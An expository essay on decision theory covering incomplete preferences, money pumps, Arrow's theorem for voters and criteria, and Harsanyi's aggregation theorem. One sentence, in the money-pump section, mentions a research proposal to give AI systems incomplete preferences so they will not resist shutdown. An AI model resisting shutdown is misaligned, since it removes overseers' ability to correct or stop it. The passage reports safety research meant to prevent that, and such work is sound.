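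The reason the theorem holds is geometric. By independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the difference between their probabilities, so we can speak of changes that count as improvements. Two improvements combined make another improvement, and so does a larger or smaller version of the same one. The improvements therefore form a cone. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its own boundary, and any such cone is the overlap of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes that raise, or at least do not lower, the expected value of one utility function. If preferences are complete, then for every change either it or its reverse is an improvement. The cone then fills a whole half-space, and one function is enough. (If she is indifferent between everything, any constant function will do.)

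The set is unique in roughly the same sense as an ordinary utility function. It still represents the same preferences if you add a constant to one of its functions, multiply one by a positive number, or include a weighted average of functions already in the set. The job-seeker's two end columns are therefore enough to represent her preferences, without listing every weight between them.

Manolo also recovers Aumann's single function by adding up functions from the set, each scaled down so that an infinite sum stays finite. The sum is higher for one lottery than another whenever the decision maker prefers it. With the stronger continuity axiom, this approach works for lotteries over any compact set of prizes, although Aumann had suggested that it fails when there are infinitely many prizes.

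But continuity cannot hold in every sense at once. The job-seeker strictly prefers a job with scores (4, 2) to B, because the two tie at a weight of 1/4 and (4, 2) scores higher at every greater weight. If pay falls from 4 to 3.999, B scores higher at a weight of 1/4, and the preference disappears. Karni and Vierø discuss a theorem by David Schmeidler which states that, under the usual definitions, if the options form a connected space and neither weak nor strict preference ever jumps like this, the preferences must be complete. They also describe a later argument by Karni that the result depends on how one derives weak preference from strict preference.

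When the set of prizes is not compact, a weaker continuity condition is enough to represent preferences by a set of expected utilities if the space of lotteries has a countable number of dimensions, but may not be if it has more, according to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) had already used such sets for people whose beliefs are imprecise as well as their tastes. Karni and Vierø measure imprecision in tastes and beliefs separately. For tastes, they use the width of the range of sure payments that a person can rank neither above nor below a lottery. If she prefers an even chance of $100 to any sure sum up to $35, and prefers any sum over $45 to the lottery, the measure is $10. For beliefs, they use the width of the range of probabilities that she considers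 possible for an event. Both measures are zero if her preferences are complete.

The functions in a set may also belong to different people. If each member of a group supplies one, the group ranks p above q only when no member prefers q and at least one prefers p, which is Pareto dominance. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) consider the harder case in which the members themselves cannot compare some options.

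### What the gap might be

The small-improvement argument rules out a tie between A and B. It leaves several explanations of what the job-seeker's indecision is.

She may not know her own preferences. Suppose there is an exact weight that reflects what she wants, and she considers every value from 1/4 to 3/4 equally likely. Then the chance that A suits her better than B is 50 per cent, and the chance that A+ does is 55 per cent, so the improvement still leaves her unsure. But if ignorance is the only problem, she can act on her average estimate of the weight, which is 1/2. At that weight A+ beats B by 2.1 to 2, so she should take A+. If she still has no preference after thinking this through, ignorance doesn't fully explain her indecision.

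A related suggestion is that people have complete preferences but express them with random errors. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) grants that such errors could explain why people choose differently on different occasions. Random errors don't explain why choices also shift systematically with how the options are presented. Laboratory tests have to separate that effect from real indecision.

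John Broome has argued that the gap is due to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Each weight between 1/4 and 3/4 is then an acceptable way to make "better job" precise. A is better than B, worse or exactly as good on each of these weights, so it is true that one of the three holds, even though nothing determines which. Someone who believes in incomparability thinks all three are false.

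Chang thinks that A and B are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. She starts with a job that is clearly worse than A, and so comparable with it, such as one with scores (1, 1). She then raises its score for interest in tiny steps until it becomes B. If such a small change in one respect can never make a comparable pair incomparable, B must also be comparable with A. The small-improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equal, so some other relation must hold between them.

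The weak point is the premise about small steps, which resembles the reasoning that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap. With the job-seeker's weights, A is better than a job scoring (1, y) as long as y is no more than 5/3, and above that the comparison fails. It is hard to believe that anyone's preferences change at exactly 5/3, but that is at least as good a reason to believe in vagueness as in parity. The mathematics is compatible with both, because the same set of functions can represent possible preferences, ways of making a word precise, or respects in which options are on a par.

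### A lottery that beats its own prizes

Sets of utility functions have an odd consequence when the options are lotteries. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. She has no preference between keeping what she owns and trading two oranges for four apples, nor between keeping what she owns and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers to toss a coin to decide which trade she makes.

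On average, the coin toss gains her one apple and one orange. Every function that values both fruits at a constant rate gives the toss a higher expected value than keeping what she has, so the set ranks the toss above her current holdings. But she will end up with one trade or the other, and she prefers neither to what she has.

Lederman proposes a principle, Negative Dominance, that forbids this. Under it, a person who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Anyone who has complete preferences and follows a reasonable decision theory satisfies the principle. Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence when preferences over several objectives are incomplete in a natural way. He develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up full independence.

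A stronger principle, that two lotteries are incomparable whenever we can pair up their outcomes so that each pair is incomparable, would give the wrong answer in some cases. Let B+ be B with a tenth of a point added to each score, and compare a coin toss between A+ and B+ with a coin toss between A and B. Pairing A+ with B and B+ with A would make the two tosses incomparable, although the first is plainly better. Negative Dominance avoids this result because it does not apply when, as here, an outcome of the first toss (A+) is better than an outcome of the second (A).

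A defender of independence can say that the consumer has a good reason to accept the toss before it happens, since it improves her prospects for both fruits. Lederman would reply that the consumer takes home the result of the toss, never an average. Whoever is right, incompleteness affects other parts of expected utility theory.

### The money pump

The best-known argument for completeness is that people with incomplete preferences can end up worse off through a series of trades, each of which their preferences allow. Suppose the job-seeker holds the offer of A+.

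1. A recruiter offers to exchange A+ for B. She prefers neither, so she may accept, and she does.
2. The recruiter offers to exchange B for A. Again she prefers neither, and again she accepts.
3. She now holds A, which is worse than A+ on both pay and interest. If she would pay to get A+ back, the recruiter can charge her for it and start again.

This money pump is weaker than the one that trapped the stamp collector, who wanted every trade. The job-seeker's preferences only permit her two trades, so she could have refused either. Still, incomplete preferences seem to be missing something if they permit someone to give up a tenth of a point on both objectives for nothing.

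The usual reply is to add a rule against accepting any option worse than one you gave up earlier. The job-seeker may exchange A+ for B, but she must then refuse A. She ends up with A+ or B, and she prefers no other available option to either. Sami Petersen has formalized a rule of this general kind and shown that agents who follow it don't pursue dominated strategies, plans that leave them worse off than another available plan. Elliott Thornley relies on this result in his proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down.

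The rule makes choices depend on the past. Two people with identical preferences might both hold B and be offered A, but one gave up A+ last week and the other never had it. The rule forbids the first to accept and allows the second to, although neither can now get A+ and their futures are the same. Johan Gustafsson, who defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks that rational choice depends only on what a person can still bring about. If he is right, both people may accept A, and the money pump works. The rule also doesn't protect someone who forgets that she gave up A+.

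Another objection is that anyone who follows the rule acts just like someone with complete preferences. In this series of choices, the job-seeker does. She exchanges A+ for B and then refuses A, as would someone who gives pay a weight of 0.4, at which B scores 2.2, A+ 1.9 and A 1.8. But if she faced the same offers again, she might keep A+, as someone with a weight of 0.6 would. An observer who had settled on 0.4 would then predict the wrong choice, whereas the set of functions allows for both.

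The money pump therefore shows that people with incomplete preferences need a rule for choosing over time. To conclude that those preferences are irrational, we must also accept Gustafsson's principle that the past is irrelevant, and people who plan ahead have some reason to reject it. The job-seeker who sees both offers coming can decide at the start not to end up with A, and she carries out that plan when she refuses A later. Completeness also matters to other money pumps, and Gustafsson thinks the one for the transitivity of "at least as good as" needs it.

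### Choosing when the functions disagree

A set of utility functions identifies the options a person should reject because she prefers something else, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining options she should take.

She could allow herself to choose any of them, or only those that at least one function in the set ranks first. These rules give different answers for the building designs that scored (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) if the client accepts every weighted sum as a reasonable view. The first rule allows (4, 4), because she prefers neither of the other designs to it. The second rule excludes it, because every weighted sum gives one of the others at least 5. If she can toss a coin between the two extreme designs, the toss averages 5 on each objective, so every function ranks the toss above (4, 4). Lederman's puzzle then arises again, because she prefers the toss to (4, 4) but does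 not prefer either of the designs it could give her.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people stay with a default unless they prefer the alternative. This would explain why undecided people often leave things as they are. It also blocks the recruiter's pump at the first step, since the job-seeker does not prefer B to A+. But people's choices then depend largely on which option is the default, and they can miss options they prefer. Suppose the job-seeker starts with A and can get A+ only by accepting B first. If she judges each exchange separately, she refuses B and never gets A+, which she prefers to A.

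A cautious person could instead judge each option by the lowest expected utility that any function in the set gives it. For the job-seeker, A and B both score 1.5 and A+ scores 1.6, so she takes A+. This rule makes her preferences complete because it gives every lottery one number, but it violates independence. A coin toss between A and B scores 2 at every weight, so she prefers the toss to either job even though she now treats the jobs as equally good.

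Caution also creates ties where she had a preference. A job with scores (0, 6) is worth 1.5 when the weight on pay is 3/4 and 4.5 when it is 1/4. B is worth 1.5 and 2.5. She prefers the first job, but both jobs have the same lowest value. She could break the tie by comparing their highest values, which would respect all her original preferences. But that ranking is lexicographic, with the worst case first, and by Debreu's argument no utility function represents it. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in a model of choice under uncertainty, where a cautious ranking that preserves every strict preference cannot be continuous.

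## Arrow's theorem, applied to people and to criteria

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are choosing a flat to share from A, B and C. Ann prefers A to B and B to C. Ben prefers B to C and C to A. Cara prefers C to A and A to B. Each of them can rank the flats, so each has a utility function. They vote on each pair. Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although no individual's preferences do.

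The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785. No utility function can represent the majority's preferences, because they are not transitive. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the flat. If the friends vote on A against B, and then on the winner against C, they get C. If they start with A against C, they get B, and if they start with B against C, they get A.

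How often cycles occur depends on how voters' rankings are distributed. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny report in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding* that if every ranking is equally likely, an election with 25 voters and 11 candidates has about an even chance of producing no Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every other by majority). But voters' rankings are not random, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much less likely.

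### Arrow's conditions

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better than majority voting. The rule takes each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and returns a preference relation for the group. Arrow wanted it to meet five conditions:

- It gives an answer whatever the individual rankings are (unrestricted domain). There are 13 ways to rank three options if we count ties, so for three people the rule must cover 2,197 combinations.
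- Its answer is always complete and transitive.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group (unanimity).
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three options and a finite number of people. Majority voting meets every condition except the second.

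The friends can still have a utility function as a group, since a utility function can represent any ordering of three flats. The theorem is about rules for combining rankings, and no rule can produce an ordering from every combination of rankings and also meet the other conditions.

Independence is the most disputed of the five. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter places it, violates it. Suppose Ann ranks four options A, B, C, D, and Ben and Cara both rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 points to 10. If Ann moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 and A wins, even though nobody has changed their ranking of A against B. *Aggregation*, a machine learning textbook chapter, shows that the Borda count satisfies a weaker condition, which lets the result between A and B also depend on how many options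 each voter places between them.

One argument for independence is that Ann can get her favourite here by lying about B. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that "irrelevant" is misleading. We can ignore what American voters thought of Abraham Lincoln when deciding whether they preferred Gore to Bush in 2000, but independence also requires us to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes as surprising how little anyone has said to justify the condition, given the theorem's fame.

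### How the proof works

Bouyssou and colleagues give a short proof, which looks for groups of people who can impose their preferences. It has two steps.

The first step shows that a group that can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the rule ranks A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A to B and everyone outside it prefers B to A. Let every member rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone outside prefer B to both A and C. The rule ranks A above B by our supposition, and B above C because everyone agrees. By transitivity, it ranks A above C. The outsiders may rank A and C either way, so by independence the rule ranks A above C whenever the whole group does. Similar arguments cover the other pairs.

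The second step shrinks the group. By unanimity, everyone together gets their way on every pair. Now take the smallest group that gets its way on some pair, say A over B, against the opposition of everyone else. Suppose it has more than one member, and that Ann is one of them. Consider these rankings:

| Who | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| The rest of her group | C | A | B |
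| Everyone else | B | C | A |

These are the rankings from the Condorcet cycle. The rule ranks A above B, because Ann's whole group prefers A to B. It cannot rank C above B, because only the rest of her group prefers C to B, and that smaller group would then have got its way against everyone else. So the rule ranks B at least as high as C, and since it ranks A above B, it also ranks A above C. But only Ann prefers A to C, so she has got her way alone, which contradicts the assumption that the smallest such group has more than one member. The smallest group is therefore a single person, and by the first step that person gets their way on every pair.

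One way to weaken the second condition is to require only strict preferences to be transitive. The group can then treat A and B as tied and B and C as tied while preferring A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that such a rule must still give power to an oligarchy, a set of people who get their way when they agree and can each veto any strict group preference they oppose. If the oligarchy includes everyone, the group treats nearly every disputed pair as a tie. If completeness is given up instead, Pareto dominance meets the other conditions, but it leaves every pair on which people disagree unranked, as the sets of utility functions in the previous section do.

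### Criteria in place of voters

The proof also applies when the rankings come from one person's criteria instead of from different people. Suppose Dana is looking for a flat of her own and cares about price, size and location. Price ranks the flats A, B, C, size ranks them B, C, A, and location ranks them C, A, B. If she prefers whichever flat does better on more criteria, her preferences are cyclic. Kenneth May suggested this explanation for cycles in people's choices in 1954.

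The theorem applies to any rule that builds Dana's overall ranking from the three separate ones. The dictator is now one of the criteria, and whenever it ranks one flat strictly above another, Dana does too.

Suppose Dana has lexicographic preferences over flats, with price first, location second and size third. She can order the flats whatever the three rankings are, she respects unanimity, and she never needs to look at a third flat to compare two. Her rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, because price decides every comparison between flats that differ in price.

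The theorem does not determine how Dana should rank flats that cost the same. But suppose we strengthen unanimity, so that a flat ranks above any flat it Pareto-dominates. Arrow's theorem then applies again to the other criteria among flats with the same price, and one of those criteria must take priority. Repeating the argument gives a lexicographic order, apart from flats that tie on every criterion. So if Dana has only rankings to work with and wants to keep the other conditions, she has to set strict priorities among her criteria.

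In *Social Choice and Multicriterion Decision-Making* (1986), Arrow and Raynaud studied how to rank many options on many criteria that may conflict or have no common measure, a problem companies and governments often face. A few years earlier, a critic named Gargaillo attacked this kind of analysis in a dispute about extending the Paris metro. Bouyssou and colleagues cite him as one of those who concluded from social choice theory that formal methods for weighing several criteria are doomed to fail.

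They think this conclusion is too radical, because people and criteria differ in several ways. Voters should usually count equally, but criteria need not, so a dictator can be less of a problem among criteria. A democracy shouldn't let one citizen always get her way, but a driver may want safety to decide between any two options that differ in safety.

The set of options also changes more often than in an election. Parties nominate candidates before the vote, whereas someone looking for a flat keeps finding new ones. This makes the Borda count less attractive for criteria than for voters. Suppose four flats rank B, A, C, D on two criteria and A, C, D, B on the third. A wins the Borda count. If somebody else rents C and D, B wins, even though Dana never seriously considered either of those flats.

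The philosopher Susan Hurley questioned whether Arrow's first condition makes sense for criteria. Ann might have had different tastes, so a voting rule should work for those too. But if A is the cheapest flat, a ranking by price has to put it first. Dana only needs a rule that works for the rankings she actually has.

In 1976 Parks, and separately Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of rankings. These versions replace independence with neutrality, which requires the overall ranking to treat two pairs of options alike if the criteria divide over them in the same way. This is a bad condition for Dana. Suppose one flat is £500 a month cheaper than another but ten minutes further from work, and a third is £5 a month cheaper than a fourth but also ten minutes further away. If the flats are otherwise the same, neutrality forbids her to choose the cheaper flat in the first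 case and the closer one in the second. Hurley's objection therefore doesn't rule out every version of the theorem, but the versions that remain depend on ignoring how large the differences are.

### When rankings cannot cycle

Majority voting may still work well when we know that certain combinations of rankings will not occur. Suppose the three friends share a flat and must decide whether to heat it to 18, 20 or 22 degrees. Ann likes it cold and ranks the temperatures 18, 20, 22. Ben ranks them 22, 20, 18. Cara likes 20 best, then 22, then 18. A majority prefers 20 to each of the others, and 22 to 18, so there is no cycle.

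Preferences like these are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, majority preferences are transitive. The favourite of the median voter, here Cara, beats every other option. Cara and everyone who likes it warmer form a majority for 20 over any colder temperature, and Cara and everyone who likes it colder form a majority for 20 over any warmer one.

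The friends' preferences about the three flats were not single-peaked along any line, which Morreau (2025) leaves the reader to check in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If three options are in a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But each flat was somebody's last choice, so none could go in the middle. The economist Amartya Sen later found a weaker condition that also prevents cycles when the number of voters is odd. Among any three options, there must be one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last.

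Discussion may help people reach this point by getting them to see a question in terms of the same dimension. Deliberative opinion polls, which ask people for their preferences before and after group discussion, have produced results consistent with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that the idea needs more testing.

Criteria can be single-peaked too. If a developer is choosing the height of a building, cost may favour a low one, the view a tall one, and the look of the street something in between. But majority rule can make poor choices even when it never cycles. Bouyssou and colleagues describe an election with 26 candidates in which 51 of 100 voters rank A first, the other 49 rank A last, and all 100 rank B second. A beats every other candidate by majority, though B looks like a good compromise. Similarly, majority rule over Dana's criteria would choose a flat that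 is slightly cheaper and slightly larger than another but an hour further from work, because it wins on two criteria out of three.

### What the rankings leave out

Suppose Dana scores each flat from 1 to 3 on each criterion, with higher scores better.

| Flat | Price | Size | Location | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Counting criteria still gives a cycle, but adding the scores gives a three-way tie. A beats B by one point on price and one on location, and B beats A by two points on size. A therefore wins on two of the three criteria, but the two flats have equal total scores. The other pairs work in the same way. Adding scores can never produce a cycle, because each flat gets a single total.

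If 3, 2 and 1 mean only first, second and third, the sum is a Borda count, which uses only the rankings and avoids the cycle by violating independence. But if the scores measure something, A might be so cheap that it deserves a 5 for price. All three rankings would stay the same, so the majority count would still give a cycle and the Borda count a tie, but the sum of the measured scores would put A first with 8. If B deserved the 5 instead, for its size, B would be first. The rankings are the same in both cases, and the cycle results from discarding the measured scores, which differ.

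Another advantage of measured scores is that the order of A, B and C does not change when Dana finds another flat. The new flat gets its own score and the old ones keep theirs.

Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people prefer one option to another, because he saw no way to say how much stronger Ann's preference must be to outweigh Ben's opposite preference. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. This is a reason to combine only rankings when the preferences belong to different people, but it is much weaker when one person is weighing price against location, because she can make the comparison herself.

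### Which comparisons are meaningful

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described conditions like Arrow's as limits on information. Each condition excludes some kind of information by requiring the overall ranking to stay the same when only that information changes. The available rules therefore depend on which facts about the scores are meaningful and which are accidents of how we wrote them down.

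| What is meaningful | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Order on each criterion separately | Any order-preserving change to one criterion's scores | One criterion decides |
| Differences on each criterion separately | A new zero and unit for one criterion | One criterion decides |
| Differences across criteria | A new zero for one criterion, or a new unit for all | Sums |
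| Levels across criteria | The same order-preserving change to every score | Worst-first rules |

The second row shows a surprising result, which Sen proved in 1970: Arrow's theorem still applies when people have utility functions whose differences have meaning, like the one von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives Ann. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, start from this result and Arrow's, and argue that the most promising way to avoid these impossibility results is to allow comparisons between people.

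If the criteria have no unit in common and we add up each flat's scores, the choice of units decides which one Dana rents. We could just as well multiply the price scores by ten, to 30, 20 and 10, and A would then win with 33, against 24 for B and 15 for C. Multiplying the size scores by ten instead makes B win, and multiplying the location scores by ten makes C win.

Other rules do no better, because of the independence condition. In Sen's framework, this condition means that the ranking of two flats depends only on those two flats' scores. Each flat has one score on each criterion, and by choosing a new zero and unit we can turn any pair of scores into any other pair in the same order. For example, 3 and 2 can become 100 and 0. Only the order never changes, so we can use only the rankings on each criterion, and Arrow's theorem still applies.

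The client who multiplied economy by looks is using a rule that depends on where the scales start, so she is not an exception. Doubling every score for economy doubles every product and leaves her ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it. Her designs scored (1, 9), (4, 4) and (9, 1) for economy and looks, and she liked the second best. If we add ten to every score for economy, the products become 99, 56 and 19, and the first design wins. She needs scales with meaningful zeros, which the second row of the table does not provide.

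Scores on separate criteria can be added once differences on those criteria are comparable. Suppose Dana would pay exactly £100 a month more to live ten minutes closer to work, wherever she starts from. This fixes the unit of location in terms of the unit of price. The zeros can still be arbitrary, because adding ten to every flat's location score raises every total by ten without changing the ranking. A weighted sum also relies on comparable differences, since its weights convert all the criteria to one unit.

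If levels are comparable but differences are not, Dana can say that a flat's location is worse than its price, but not by how much. She can then compare flats by their worst scores, a rule known as maximin. Leximin extends this rule by breaking ties with the second-worst score, then the third-worst, and so on. A flat that scores 2 on all three criteria beats one that scores 5, 5 and 1 because its worst score is higher. Sums favour the second flat by 11 to 6, but relabelling the scores can reverse this ranking. If we relabel 2 as 10 and 5 as 11 everywhere, the order of all the scores stays the same, but sums now favour the first flat by 30 to 23. Leximin favours the first flat under both sets of labels.

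Grades provide this kind of information. If everyone uses words like "good" and "poor" in the same way and the number of people is odd, ranking options by their median grade meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grades allow things his framework had ruled out. But if one person's "good" may be another's "poor", grades contain no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely related to his applies.

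Leximin has no dictator among the criteria, because any of them can be the one on which a flat does worst. In Blackorby and Bossert's terms, maximin gives the power to a position, the lowest score, rather than to a criterion. Leximin is still lexicographic and, like the job-seeker's ranking by lowest and then highest value, cannot be represented by a real-valued utility function if there are at least two criteria and scores vary continuously.

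A family of rules named after Serge Kolm and Robert Pollak avoids this problem while still giving extra weight to low scores. A flat with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ gets the number

−(exp(−γs₁) + exp(−γs₂) + exp(−γs₃))

where γ is a positive number that controls how much low scores matter. When γ is close to zero, the rule ranks flats almost as a sum does, and when γ is very large it is close to maximin. Of the two flats above, it prefers the uneven one when γ is 1 and the even one when γ is 2. Each of these rules is a utility function. But they require scores with a common unit, because changing the unit has the same effect as changing γ.

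So much depends on where comparisons between criteria come from, and Dana has an advantage here over the three friends. Bouyssou and colleagues point out that a person weighing criteria already has some overall preferences. She may know that she prefers both A and B to C and be unsure only how A compares with B. An analyst can ask her about easy cases, real or invented, and use her answers to work out how she trades one criterion for another. If Dana has no settled answers, she is in the same position as the job-seeker with a range of weights, and some flats will remain incomparable for her.

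The friends cannot do this, because the group is not a person who can say how much of Ben's convenience a given amount of Ann's is worth. Ann and Ben can each give their own answer, but their answers may differ, and combining them is the original problem.

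## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for a weighted sum

A group that wants to choose consistently must weigh its members' interests against one another. The economist John Harsanyi proved a strong version of this in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and so do the group's. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is (Pareto indifference). Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

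Harsanyi's theorem is the best argument for giving a group a single number, because none of its premises involves adding utilities. It doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which is about rules that must work for every combination of rankings. Weymark (1991) notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's theorem takes one set of individual preferences as given. If anyone's tastes changed, the weights could change too.

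### A proof with two people

Suppose Cara is sending Ann and Ben on holiday, and each of them can go to Cardiff, Bangkok or Amsterdam. Both like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4 for Ann and 1/10 for Ben. Cara's utility is 0 if both go to Amsterdam and 1 if both go to Cardiff. Suppose it is 0.6 if Ann goes to Cardiff and Ben to Amsterdam. The following steps, adapted from *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025), derive her utility for sending both to Bangkok.

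1. Cara considers sending Ann to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam. Ann would be just as happy with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and Ben goes to Amsterdam either way. By Pareto indifference, Cara is indifferent too, so this is worth 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45.
2. Cara could toss a coin to send both to Cardiff or both to Amsterdam, which is worth 1/2 on average. Or she could toss it to decide which of them goes to Cardiff while the other goes to Amsterdam. Each traveller has an even chance of Cardiff in both cases, so Cara must be indifferent. Sending only Ben to Cardiff is therefore worth 0.4, and sending only Ben to Bangkok is worth 1/10 × 0.4 = 0.04.
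3. The same comparison works with Bangkok in place of Cardiff. A toss between both going to Bangkok and both going to Amsterdam is as good as a toss to decide which one goes to Bangkok. Sending both to Bangkok is therefore worth 0.45 + 0.04 = 0.49.

The same reasoning gives 0.6 times Ann's utility plus 0.4 times Ben's for any pair of holidays. The utilities add because the coin tosses let Cara compare both people getting something with an even chance of either one getting it alone.

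The proof assumes that Cara can choose each traveller's destination independently of the other's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof relied on a similar assumption, which he made explicit only in 1992. The assumption fails for the friends who share a flat, because they all get the same one. The theorem still holds for them, but the weights may not be unique. If Ann's utility for each flat equals Ben's, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same ranking as weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

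Pareto indifference also allows negative weights. Cara could maximise Ann's utility minus Ben's and still be indifferent whenever both of them were. Harsanyi acknowledged in a note that ruling this out takes another postulate. The usual one is strong Pareto, which adds that the group prefers one lottery to another if at least one member does and no member prefers the other. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states that, with this condition, there are weights that are positive for everyone.

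A group that combines utilities in some way other than a weighted sum can choose one option when all its members prefer another. Suppose Cara chooses for Ann and Ben by maximising the expected product of their utilities. She can give them both a holiday worth 0.4 to each, or toss a coin to decide which of them goes to Cardiff and which to Amsterdam. One of those trips is worth 1 to each of them and the other 0. Both prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 0.5. But the product is 0 however the coin lands and 0.16 if both get the first holiday, so Cara chooses the first holiday.

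The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI system designed to act on everyone's behalf should do what people would want on reflection. The post concludes that the system should add up people's utilities, since any alternative could lead it to choose something worse for everyone. That follows only if the system and all the people satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi conceded that people sometimes violate them, and suggested using the preferences they would have with perfect information and perfect logic.

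The argument also works only if everyone agrees about the odds. Suppose Ann thinks a ball drawn from an urn is 80 per cent likely to be red, and Ben thinks it is 80 per cent likely to be blue. They can make a bet in which the winner gains one point of utility, the loser loses one, and each loses another 0.1 by taking part. Each expects to gain 0.5, so a group that respects their preferences will approve the bet. Yet with equal weights, their total utility falls by 0.2 whichever colour is drawn. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a group can both respect unanimous preferences before the result is known and judge options by their results when everyone shares the same known probabilities, but not when people use their own probabilities.

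### Adding up criteria

Harsanyi's theorem also applies to one person's criteria. Suppose Dana ranks gambles separately by price, size and location, and these three rankings and her overall preferences all satisfy the axioms. If she is indifferent between any two gambles that tie in all three rankings, her overall utility is a weighted sum of one utility for price, one for size and one for location.

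*Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's standard work on what they called multiattribute utility, examines when people's preferences have this form. Two of its conditions are central.

- Under utility independence, a person's preferences among gambles on one objective, with the others held fixed, don't depend on the level at which they are fixed.
- Under additive independence, only the chances on each objective taken separately matter, and not which results occur together.

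Let f(x) and g(y) be utilities for two objectives, each running from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. Additive independence gives

u(x, y) = a f(x) + b g(y), with a + b = 1

If each objective is utility independent of the other, but additive independence may fail, the result is

u(x, y) = a f(x) + b g(y) + (1 − a − b) f(x) g(y)

Keeney and Raiffa called this form multiplicative because, when the last coefficient isn't zero, u can be shifted and rescaled into a product of one term for each objective. With three or more objectives, the form requires utility independence for groups of objectives as well as for single ones.

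The client who multiplied economy by looks satisfies utility independence. With looks fixed at any positive score, she ranks gambles on economy by their average score. But she violates additive independence. An even chance of scoring 1 on both objectives or 3 on both is worth 5 to her. A design that scores 1 on one objective and 3 on the other, with a coin deciding which, is worth only 3. In both gambles, each objective has an even chance of scoring 1 or 3, but she prefers the first.

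Another client might judge a design by the lower of its two scores. If looks score 9, she is indifferent between an economy score of 4 for certain and an even chance of 2 or 6, since both average 4. If looks score 4, the gamble averages 3 and she prefers the certain 4. Her attitude to gambles on economy depends on looks, so she violates utility independence. She also violates additive independence, because the two gambles offered to the first client are worth 2 and 1 to her. Neither formula fits her preferences, but she still has a utility function and satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

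Additive independence plays the same role for criteria as Pareto indifference does for people, but it is harder to justify. If Ann minds where Ben goes on holiday, her own utility can take that into account. Price has no utility function that could take size into account, so only Dana's overall preferences can reflect how the two interact. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk similarly point out that measuring a person's well-being by adding up goods such as pleasure and achievement rules out any interaction between those goods. The case for a weighted sum is therefore stronger for a group of people than for one person with competing objectives.

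### Where the weights come from

The axioms don't determine the weights. Ann's weight is 0.6 because Cara valued sending only Ann to Cardiff at 0.6, but Cara could have valued it at 0.01 and still satisfied every axiom. The weight also depends on the units. If we measure Ann's utility from 0 to 100, her weight drops to 0.006 and the ranking stays the same. Equal weights therefore treat Ann and Ben equally only if one unit of Ann's utility matters as much as one unit of Ben's, and we can't establish that from their preferences over lotteries.

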